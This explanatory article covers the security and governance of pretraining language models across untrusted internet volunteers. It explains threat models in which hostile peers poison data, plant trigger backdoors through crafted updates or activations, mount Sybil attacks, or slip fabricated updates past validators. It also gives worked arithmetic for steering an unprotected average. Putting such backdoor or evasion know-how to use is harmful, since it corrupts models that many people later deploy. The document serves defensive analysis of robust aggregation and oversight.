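# Safety and oversight of AI models pretrained on untrusted volunteer computers

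## How strangers' computers can train one model

In decentralised training, many independent computer owners jointly train one machine-learning model over the internet instead of inside a single data centre. Since about 2024, several startups have used it for pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of making a large language model. Some projects choose their participants, while others let anyone with suitable hardware join. One of these open runs produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The organisers of an open run know little about who owns the machines or what software they actually run, so a dishonest participant might damage the model or hide something in it. A government that tracks AI development by watching large data centres might also fail to notice the run.

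### Why peers must keep exchanging updates

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a prediction of the next one. Pretraining usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of text and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall as each weight increases. Finally, it adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 of these updates, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

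The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism. Every peer (a contributor to the run, with one or more machines) holds the whole model and computes a gradient on its own portion of the batch. The peers average their gradients and all apply the same average, so their copies stay identical. Without this exchange, two copies training on different text would drift apart and become two separate models, each trained on half the data.

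Inside a data centre the exchange is quick, because the links between machines carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds. Internet links carry hundreds of megabits per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Epoch AI calculated that, to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, a peer would have to send and receive 671 billion 32-bit numbers at each update. Over a 60 Mbps connection, a typical home upload speed, each update would take about eight days, and all 235,000 updates would take roughly 5,000 years. By the same calculation, the largest model that peers could synchronise in ten minutes over such a link has about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

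Machine failures are an obstacle too, along with slow links. Ordinary training software waits for every machine at every step, so one failure stops them all. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta owned the cluster and could restart from a saved copy, but if contributors left every few minutes, a run that restarted each time would hardly advance.

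### Fewer and smaller messages

Most later work builds on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind that makes the exchanges rarer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated averaging, a technique for training on data that stays with its owners. A round goes as follows. Every worker starts from the same shared weights and trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. It then subtracts the weights it has reached from the weights it started with. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, the total change from all the local steps, and the worker sends this in place of H separate gradients. With k workers, shared weights θ and local results θ₁ to θₖ, the average is

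Δ = (1/k) · [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

An "outer" optimiser uses Δ to move the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and the next round begins from there.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500, so they communicated 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism. Their model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same computation and data. Making the same number of updates one after another gave 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

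The largest of these models had only 400 million parameters, and the penalty seems to grow with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates from later scaling experiments that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times the compute of a centralised run to reach equal quality. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has trained a language model with anywhere near 10,000 full copies.

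Rare exchanges also make a peer's work harder to check. An ordinary gradient comes from one batch and one known set of weights, so another machine with the same batch can recompute it in a single step. To recompute a pseudo-gradient, that machine has to repeat all of the peer's local steps.

A DiLoCo message is still as large as the model. Two standard kinds of compression shrink it: sparsification, which sends only some of the values, and quantisation, which stores each value in fewer bits. Both throw information away. Error feedback limits the damage, because each peer keeps what it did not send in a local buffer and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient. SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) present in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combines all of this with DiLoCo's local steps. Write Δ for a peer's pseudo-gradient in the current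 round, e for its error buffer and m for the message it sends. Then

m = Q(Top-k(β·e + Δ))

new e = β·e + Δ − m

new θ = θ − α · (average of m over all peers)

Each peer keeps a buffer of what its earlier messages left out. It multiplies this buffer by β (0.95 in the experiments) and adds the new pseudo-gradient. From every block of 4,096 values in the result, it picks the k largest by absolute value, and the quantiser Q rounds those to a few bits. The peer sends these rounded values as its message and stores whatever the message left out as the new buffer. All peers then average the messages they have received, and α sets how far the shared weights move.

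For example, local training might call for a change of 0.1 to one weight every round, in a block where the computer sends only values above 0.25. The buffered total is 0.1 after one round, 0.195 after two and about 0.285 after three, so the computer sends the change in the third round. Small but persistent changes are therefore sent late, while noise that flips direction from round to round mostly cancels in the buffer.

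Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight peers:

| Method | Size of one message | Exchanges in the run | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps, 3.12% of values sent | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps, 0.78% of values sent | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

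Message size multiplied by the number of messages gives a peer's total over the whole run, which falls from about 2,500 GB to under 3 GB with almost no increase in loss. Oddly, sending 3% of the values works better than sending all of them, as DiLoCo does. Sarfi and colleagues favour the explanation that the error buffer serves the same function as DiLoCo's outer momentum, and they support it with tests in which a local, pruned momentum performed as well as the original. Loss still rises with more peers. With 50 local steps, the best SparseLoCo loss was 2.78 for eight peers and 2.88 for 32.

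The larger Covenant-72B run kept 64 values in each block of 4,096, using two bits for each value and twelve for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 it would need uncompressed, which is the 146-fold compression that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B*. The buffer also makes messages harder to verify, because it stays on the peer's machine and contains remnants of all earlier rounds. Without it, even an exact repetition of the current round's training will not reproduce the message.

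### Splitting the model itself

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both assume that each peer can hold the entire model. This excludes most volunteers when the model is large. Lidin and colleagues, for example, expected every peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Pipeline parallelism lets peers with less memory take part by splitting the model's layers into consecutive stages, so that each peer holds only one stage.

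Agora, a system from the startup Pluralis Research, uses pipeline parallelism across stages and data parallelism within each stage. A coordinating program called a trainer, which holds no weights, sends a piece of text to a peer in the first stage. That peer returns its activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. The trainer forwards them to a peer in the next stage, and the process repeats until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel back along the same route, and each peer uses them to update its own layers. Several peers hold copies of each stage, so if one disappears, the trainer can use another. To stop these copies from drifting apart, peers in the same stage average a rotating 5% of their weights every 20 steps.

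Peers here send activations constantly, whereas DiLoCo's peers send one big message per round. In Agora's 8.6-billion-parameter model, each token corresponds to 5,120 numbers at a stage boundary, so a 4,096-token sequence comes to about 671 megabits and would take more than three seconds to send over a 200 Mbps link. Avraham and colleagues reduce this by designing the model so that everything the layers add to the activations lies in a shared subspace with about 51 dimensions. A peer then sends 51 coordinates per token instead of 5,120 numbers, and the receiver reconstructs the rest exactly, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold.

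This design becomes more efficient as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the size of the activations but quadruples the computation inside a stage, so each peer spends a smaller share of its time on communication. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin et al., 2023) named this the square-cube law and found that some of the larger models could already train at peak efficiency over links of a few hundred megabits per second.

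### Who owns the machines, and who may join

Large AI companies use some of the same techniques to spread a training run over several of their own sites, because power for a single giant site is hard to obtain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling this distributed training and gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newer version of the method, designed for training across distant data centres. One organisation controls every machine in such a run, so it has no reason to expect sabotage from its own hardware.

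Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training that uses a community's machines and has no central coordinator. They acknowledge that nothing yet meets this definition strictly. A company, Prime Intellect, organised their own example, INTELLECT-1. In Agora's public run, Pluralis owned all the computers that did the averaging and all those that held the first and last stages. A more usable definition is that training is decentralised when many independent owners train one model together over the internet, whatever central services help them.

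Decentralised runs differ in who may take part. INTELLECT-1 was a whitelisted run, in which the organisers approved each participant. In a permissionless run, anyone may join without approval, though there can still be conditions. Agora has a gatekeeping service, the Authorizer, which can require a minimum of memory and bandwidth, checks that the applicant runs an unmodified copy of the software, and issues a short-lived credential that the operator can decline to renew. These checks filter machines and accounts, but the operator learns little from them about people or their intentions. Avraham and colleagues concede that once a peer has joined, the operator has no privileged way to confirm that the peer is doing the work.

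### What a hostile peer controls and what it may want

Security researchers usually consider the worst case, a Byzantine peer, which may send anything, whether through error or malice. What such a peer can reach depends on how the training run divides the work.

Under data parallelism, a peer controls the text it trains on. The organisers may assign it a portion of the dataset, but it trains on its own machine, so they can only infer from the result whether it used that portion. A peer can poison the model through its data by training correctly on corrupted text. It can also skip the training and write whatever numbers it likes into its update. This kind of tampering is more general, because the peer can submit any update that bad data could have produced, as well as many that no data would produce.

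A peer in the middle of a pipeline never handles the text, but it controls the activations it passes forward and the gradients it passes back. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to abuse this position, including sending constants or random noise, flipping signs, replaying old values, and adding distortions small enough to pass for normal variation. Honest peers further along compute with the corrupted input, so the fault may become visible only several stages later and the wrong machine may be blamed. Such a peer can also tamper with the model more subtly, without needing the dataset. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviour from a single intermediate stage, though in the shorter training that follows pretraining.

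A party can also gain power by posing as many peers, which is called a Sybil attack. Any safeguard that relies on an honest majority is therefore only as strong as the barriers to opening more accounts. Lidin and colleagues treat their count of blockchain identifiers as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identifier can change hands. But one participant can also hold several identifiers, so the true number could be lower. In a pipeline, a party with an identity in each stage open to outsiders could also copy the parts of the model held in those stages, piece by piece.

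Some malicious peers simply want to wreck the run, but success usually exposes them, because the loss rises. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They need the model to keep improving normally and to behave well on every test that lacks the trigger. Free-riders aren't trying to change the model. Where a run pays contributors, as Covenant-72B's did, they can profit by copying someone else's update or inventing a plausible one, which wastes places in the run and dilutes the averaged updates. Finally, a peer may try to recover other people's data from updates and activations, which carry traces of the text behind them. This matters little for a run on public web pages, but it would matter a great deal for the privately held data that Kryś and colleagues hope decentralised training could one day use.

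### Counting training compute

The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. For each token, the forward pass, which makes the prediction, uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it costs 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, costs twice as much, or 4N. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

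C = 6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs of the time, at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading companies' largest models.

The formula counts useful arithmetic in an idealised model, so real runs differ from it. For Agora's model, with 8.6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, it gives 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, but Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²², nearly a fifth more. One likely reason is that Agora's peers repeat the forward computation during the backward pass to save memory. The formula also leaves out work that peers do and the run then discards. These differences matter little when comparing runs that differ by factors of ten or a thousand, but they could matter for a run close to a legal limit.

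Compute governance, the oversight of AI development through the chips and data centres it needs, has relied on the most capable models coming from large, visible clusters. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do and can be measured, so some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount. Large clusters are also hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, more power than 80,000 households use, and only a few companies can buy and house that many chips. Regulators therefore have few sites and owners to watch, and they know where to go if a run has to be stopped. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the leading companies. A run spread across thousands of scattered machines has no single site to inspect and may have no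 single owner to question.

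## What the live training runs have shown

People lent spare computing power to research projects long before anyone tried to train a language model that way. In the largest such project, Folding@home, volunteers simulate how proteins move to aid drug discovery. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI. But its volunteers could run their simulations separately, whereas joint training requires computers to exchange results every few minutes. In 2021 Michael Diskin and colleagues described joint training over the internet in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*. Despite the word "Open" in the title, Lidin and colleagues class this work among the efforts that relied on whitelisted contributors.

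The table below lists the main pretraining runs since then. The compute figures come from the 6ND formula, except for Pluralis-8B's, which Avraham and colleagues measured. Details of the other recent runs come from Pluralis' *What is Agora?* and Cruz's *Orion-100B*. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues ran it on the first two models as well as their own.

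| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10²² | Approved peers, up to 14 at once | MMLU 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved peers | MMLU 24.2 |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5B | 36.6B | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Anyone with a suitable GPU | Groundwork for Agora |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware | MMLU 67.1 |
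| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6B | 500B | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable GPU, about 60 at once | Loss slightly above a centralised reference |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100B | 1.1B | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Organisers' machines only | Stopped after two days to save money |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13B | 62.4B | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Outside contributors | Systems test |

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much training it received. Orion-100B, the largest model here, received the least compute.

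### Runs with approved participants

INTELLECT-1 scaled DiLoCo from the 400-million-parameter models of the original experiments to 10 billion parameters. Each peer had eight Nvidia H100 chips, which trained for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for about eight, so the chips were busy 82% of the time. Epoch AI estimated that the finished model would score around 98 on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is similar to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model from the same period with about the same training compute. The comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that training over the internet wasted most of the compute.

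Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network with nearly five times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but the model did worse on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. They tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the project's first run and described the project as ongoing. Consilience also used different data and a different optimiser from INTELLECT-1, either of which could explain the gap. Sabotage by strangers is an unlikely cause because the organisers had approved every participant. A weak result from an open run would be poor evidence of an attack, because a run without strangers can turn out just as badly.

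Both companies have also worked on post-training, the shorter stage that follows pretraining. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for INTELLECT-2 but trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Nous Research post-trained its Hermes 4.3 model entirely on Psyche, using machines in data centres.

### Covenant-72B

The Covenant-72B run trained a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, and its organisers did not choose the participants. The company Covenant AI ran it on Bittensor, a blockchain network where people earn tokens for AI-related computing. In each round, peers trained for 20 minutes and uploaded their compressed pseudo-gradients to cloud storage. A validator, a machine that scores peers' work, then used a system called Gauntlet to select up to 20 submissions. All peers downloaded the selected updates and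 averaged them. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

At least 70 different peers contributed to the run. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and the validator used 16.9 of them. The run lasted 6,190 rounds of a little over 21 minutes each, or about 91 days.

Anyone could join this run, but a small central team still had to adjust the training as it went. Fewer peers took part than the team had planned for in the original schedule, so they held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 local steps to give the run time to reach its token target. When the loss later stopped improving, they cut the step size for the shared weights by about a third, which helped.

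The finished Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own clusters on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Covenant-72B scored lower, at 80.6 against 84.3. Its MMLU lead depended on the final 90 rounds, when the organisers switched from web text to a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. That phase used just over 1% of the training tokens but raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Much of the comparison therefore reflects the choice of data, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not fully controlled.

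LLaMA-2-70B is also old. Meta released it in July 2023, and its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest models at the end of 2025 had already used hundreds of times more. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is rather old-fashioned for 2026. Unvetted peers can evidently train a competent language model together, but nobody has yet tried this with a model near the frontier.

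### Who the volunteers were

Each peer in Covenant's training run was expected to supply eight B200 chips, hardware unlike the household computer that the word "volunteer" suggests. Cruz puts the cost of renting those chips at about $50 an hour, so a peer that stayed for all 91 days would have paid roughly $109,000. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) encourages the household picture by describing the peers as anonymous miners on home internet connections. The connections may have resembled domestic ones, since the organisers designed for 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up.

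Peers received tokens for accepted work, and most were probably small professional operators or people renting servers in the hope of a profit. Cruz calls the run permissionless in its protocol but "emphatically not in the participation sense". Cruz works on a competing system from Macrocosmos and has an interest in making this criticism, but the hardware requirement supports it.

High hardware costs may deter casual vandals, but a determined attacker could find this kind of run attractive. Each average combined about 17 updates, so one peer supplied around 6% of the total. An attacker controlling five peers would have supplied nearly 30%, for about $250 an hour in rented hardware. An attacker who could get fabricated updates past the validator would have needed even less hardware.

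Pluralis's runs are closer to the ordinary meaning of "volunteer". Node0-7.5B accepted graphics cards with 16 GB of memory, which many gaming computers have, but Spheron's *Pluralis Node0-7.5B* explains how to join that run with a rented cloud machine. For Pluralis-8B, the company limited contributors to consumer graphics cards and one type of data-centre card, the L40S. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines belonging to 176 operators, many of whom they do not know personally. The two most common consumer cards accounted for 55% of the machines.

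But the median machine had 504 GB of main memory, many times what a typical home computer has, which suggests that many contributors used servers. Pluralis describes a mixture of home machines, instances from large cloud providers, and machines run by small operators who sell computing time through online marketplaces.

Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. Only Pluralis operated the first and last stages of the pipeline, which held 30% of the nominal computing capacity during a stable part of the run. The company also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were the same type as its other machines, Pluralis provided about 56% of the total capacity. The run's success is therefore weaker evidence that a run depending mainly on outsiders would succeed.

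### Runs since March 2026

Pluralis-8B provides the fullest public record of how outside contributors behave. Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of its 60,000 steps and then opened the run. Over the next five weeks, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting repeat visits. Demand was well above capacity, and 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join ever got in, typically after waiting several hours.

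To measure the effect of this turnover, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same compression and averaging method. Any difference between the two loss curves should come from the public run's unreliable, mismatched machines. The reference curve was slightly lower, though it covered only the first 27,000 steps. Per unit of nominal computing capacity, the public run processed tokens at 63% of the rate of a standard centralised setup. The turnover therefore slowed this model's training somewhat but did little visible harm to its quality.

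The next run, Pluralis-13B, tested having peers send activations directly to one another instead of relaying them through a trainer. This should reduce delays, but it also removes a point where an operator could inspect the traffic. Pluralis says it is carrying out further open runs.

Orion-100B split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages, with three copies of each, on 48 A100 chips in five American data centres. The model trained at about 65% of the speed Cruz would expect if the chips were all in one place. It trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, so the run was a test of the training system. Macrocosmos plans to admit untrusted contributors later, so the run does not yet provide evidence about hostile peers.

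Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over control of the network. Its founder said the company would continue its training work elsewhere and announce new projects soon, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. The group that took over its part of Bittensor switched to a different method, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Each contestant took the current best model, trained it privately on data of their own choosing and submitted the result, instead of averaging updates with other contestants as before. An evaluator ran both versions on the same text, and the new model replaced the current best if it predicted the text better by a set margin.

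This contest ran 2,163 comparisons between June and August 2026, and the champion changed 203 times. The best model has 8.6 billion parameters and scores 75.3 on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B with about an eighth of the parameters. The developers have not documented the training data or any check for test questions in it, so some of that lead may come from contestants training on those questions.

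The winner of the contest supplies every weight of the new champion, and the next contestants build on it. This gives an attacker more influence than in Covenant-72B, where each peer's update was one of about 17 in the average. The selection rule measures only how well the model predicts ordinary text. A contestant could honestly improve those predictions and plant a backdoor in the same submission, and later champions might inherit it.

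In April, BlockEden.xyz reported plans for a trillion-parameter run on the same part of Bittensor within about four weeks. The starting model for the next contest is smaller, with about 110 billion parameters, all still at random values, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a user's copy of the model card. In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center concluded from 36 interviews and a survey of nearly 30 projects and standards that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

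### Attacks, faults and rejected updates

Cruz gives a first-hand account of an attack on a live run. In June 2025 Macrocosmos opened the training of a 15-billion-parameter model to anyone, with the layers split into five stages. The run collapsed almost immediately, which Cruz attributes to "a combination of system overload and adversarial attacks". The team then spent months on controlled experiments with a model a tenth of the size. Cruz does not describe what the attackers sent, how many there were or how much of the damage they caused. The episode shows that hostile participants can turn up as soon as a run opens, but it provides little evidence about which defences would have stopped them.

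Live pretraining contests had raised similar concerns before. A Macrocosmos paper on an earlier contest has sections on hoarding models and on preventing cabals and exploits. In its overview of Agora, Pluralis also expects any long run to eventually attract peers who join in order to disrupt it.

Most of the irregularities in the published records have several possible explanations. Around step 40,000 of Pluralis-8B, a large group of contributor machines left at the same moment. The loss was disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator may have withdrawn, a computing provider may have failed, or the network may have had a fault. In the first two cases, many apparently separate machines depended on one party, so counting machines would overstate how independent the contributors were.

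The admission records are ambiguous too. Pluralis turned away 3.3 million requests to join, nearly all because the run was full or the request was malformed. Fewer than 0.5% failed for other reasons, which are grouped into one category covering outdated software, altered software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens. Someone who had forgotten to install an update would be counted with someone who had modified the program to cheat.

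Far more updates went unexplained in the Covenant-72B run. On average the validator left out 7.5 submissions per round, or about 46,000 over the whole run. Some were surplus, because the organisers deliberately kept more peers active than they needed. But the average round used 16.9 updates when there was room for 20, so unless the number of submissions varied widely between rounds, the validator was also rejecting some. Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, low quality and suspected copying, but don't say how often each occurred. A rejected update could have come from a faulty machine, a free-rider or a saboteur. An attacker whose updates passed the checks would appear in the records as an ordinary contributor.

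At Pluralis, Avraham and colleagues trained a model of about one billion parameters and deliberately made some machines stall or disconnect while the peers were averaging their weights. Training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected peers completed the averaging, and it recovered once the faulty machines had gone. All of these faults involved missing or late data. Tolerating them does not protect against a Byzantine peer, which can send complete data on time but with the wrong values.

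Covenant-72B's benchmark score of 67.1 does not show whether the model has a backdoor either. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report on the model, describes judging the run's health by its loss, its benchmark results and comparisons with other models. These measures would probably reveal a crude attempt to ruin the model, but they would miss a well-made backdoor because the test questions do not contain its trigger.

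Covenant AI has published the final model and intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers can look for hidden behaviour, though without knowing the trigger. The peers' individual messages would help them trace any suspicious change to its sender. Each message is about 2 GB at the run's compression rate, so an archive of every accepted update would be roughly 200 terabytes, which is large but affordable for a project of this size.

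## What the mathematics of robust averaging guarantees

Once an update has passed a run's checks, the damage it can do depends on how the peers combine it with the others. A plain average sets no limit at all. Suppose that 17 peers, about as many as Covenant-72B combined in each round, report how far to move one weight. Sixteen honest peers send 1 and a dishonest one sends −100. The average is

(16 × 1 − 100) / 17 = −4.94

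so the weight moves in the wrong direction, and almost five times as far as it should. The median of the same 17 numbers is 1. If the software first caps every number at size 1, so that −100 becomes −1, the average is 15/17, or 0.88.

A peer that knows the other updates can choose the average. To make it −1, the peer sends 17 × (−1) − 16 = −33. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same method works on updates containing any number of values, and on any weighted average that gives the dishonest peer a nonzero weight.

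Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with an estimate that a minority of bad updates cannot shift arbitrarily far. However, an open pretraining run meets only some of the conditions that the proofs require.

### The main rules

The simplest rules treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values peers sent for that weight. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of dishonest peers it should withstand. The geometric median instead treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and finds the point with the smallest total distance to the updates.

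Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, selects one peer's update and discards the others. With n peers, at most f of them dishonest, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. If Krum also counted the distances to the farthest updates, two dishonest peers could defeat it together. One would send an extreme value to shift the average of all the updates, and the other would send that shifted average, which Krum would then select.

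In a large model, a big change to one weight barely affects an update's overall distance from the others. If honest updates typically differ from their average by 1 on each of 72.7 billion weights, their distance from it is √(72.7 billion), or about 270,000. Changing a single weight by 10,000 increases that distance by less than 0.1%, so Krum could easily select the altered update. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) explains that Bulyan addresses this by running Krum repeatedly to collect n − 2f updates, then averaging, for each weight, only the n − 4f values closest to the median.

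Centred clipping keeps every update but limits its pull. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from an estimate v, normally the previous round's result, and compute

new v = v + average over all peers of (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is the update from peer i, the double bars denote length, and τ is the limit on each peer's pull. An update within τ of the estimate counts in full, and the formula shortens the pull of any other update to τ. In the example above, starting from v = 0 with τ = 1, the first pass gives 0.88, the second gives 0.93, and further passes settle at 0.94. The liar still has some influence, but no more by sending −1,000,000 than by sending −100.

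The table shows how many dishonest peers out of 17 the standard proofs allow for each rule.

| Rule | What it does | Dishonest peers allowed, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages everything | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extremes for each weight, averages the rest | 8 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point closest to all updates in total | 8 |
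| Krum | Selects the update closest to its neighbours | 7 |
| Bulyan | Repeats Krum, then averages around the median | 3 |
| Centred clipping | Caps each update's pull, then averages | 1 |

These counts rank the rules poorly because they leave out how large an error each rule permits. Centred clipping has the weakest proof here, covering at most 10% dishonest peers, yet it did best in almost all of Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments. Its proof also contains a constant of 4,000, so with one dishonest peer in 17, the permitted error is about 15 times the typical distance between two honest updates, which is hardly a useful limit. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten this limit.

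Engineers have sometimes used a method for years before anyone proved it robust. They often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) contains a robustness proof for an adapted version, but the first proof for MultiKrum itself came from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

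### A common measure of robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a definition that allows rules to be compared. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average over S of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average of the group. Nobody knows which peers are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be the honest one. The number κ then limits the rule's squared error to a multiple of the honest peers' own spread. If all honest peers send the same update, their spread is zero and the rule must return exactly that update.

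No rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f). For example, suppose 14 peers send 0, three send 1, and up to three are dishonest. If the three that sent 1 are dishonest, the honest peers all agree, so the rule must return 0. But the three dishonest peers may instead be among those that sent 0. The honest average is then 3/14, and the rule still returns 0 because it receives the same values. The squared error divided by the honest variance is 3/11, or 0.27, which equals f / (n − 2f). With 17 peers, this minimum is 0.07 for one dishonest peer, 0.71 for five and 8 for eight, so the guarantee becomes very weak well before the attackers reach a majority.

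The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of the minimum κ unless close to half the peers are dishonest. For Krum and both kinds of median, κ stays around 1 even when very few peers are dishonest. Allouah and colleagues correct this by replacing each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, before applying the rule.

They also prove what a robust rule achieves over a whole training run. After T rounds, the best model found satisfies

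‖gradient of the honest peers' average loss‖² ≤ 4κG² + C / T

Here G² measures how much honest peers' gradients differ because their data differ, and C depends on the starting loss and on how sharply the loss curves. The second term shrinks as training continues, but the first remains, so training ends near a point where the honest loss is flat, at a distance that depends on κ and on how much the data differ.

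### An honest majority, limited noise and similar data

If half or more of the peers may be dishonest, no rule based on the updates alone can work in general, because they don't show which half is honest. At the rental prices for Covenant-72B's hardware, an attacker could supply nine of 17 updates for about $450 an hour.

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for an honest majority by giving the server a small, trusted sample of data. The server weights each update by how much it lowers the loss on that sample, and the proof requires only one honest peer. The training run then depends on whoever holds the sample and scores the updates.

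Noise in the honest gradients is also a problem, because each peer computes its gradient from a limited batch of text. Krum's original proof requires η · √d · σ to be smaller than the length of the true gradient, where d is the number of weights, σ is the noise per weight and η depends on the numbers of peers and attackers. For 17 peers and three attackers, η is 7.9, so the noise in an honest update must be less than about 13% of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, so the condition eventually fails for any fixed batch size.

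Rules that estimate a typical update can also fail without an attacker. Suppose a weight matters only for a rare word, and only three of 17 peers have text containing it. If those three send an update of 1 and the others send 0, the average is 0.18 but the median is 0, so the weight never changes. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this effect with images of handwritten digits, making each digit half as common as the one before. Models trained with rules based on the median or geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, because they learned only the two most common digits. The researchers warn that language data often have a similar long tail of rare cases. Larger batches largely solve this problem when all peers draw on the same data, because most peers then see some of the rare cases.

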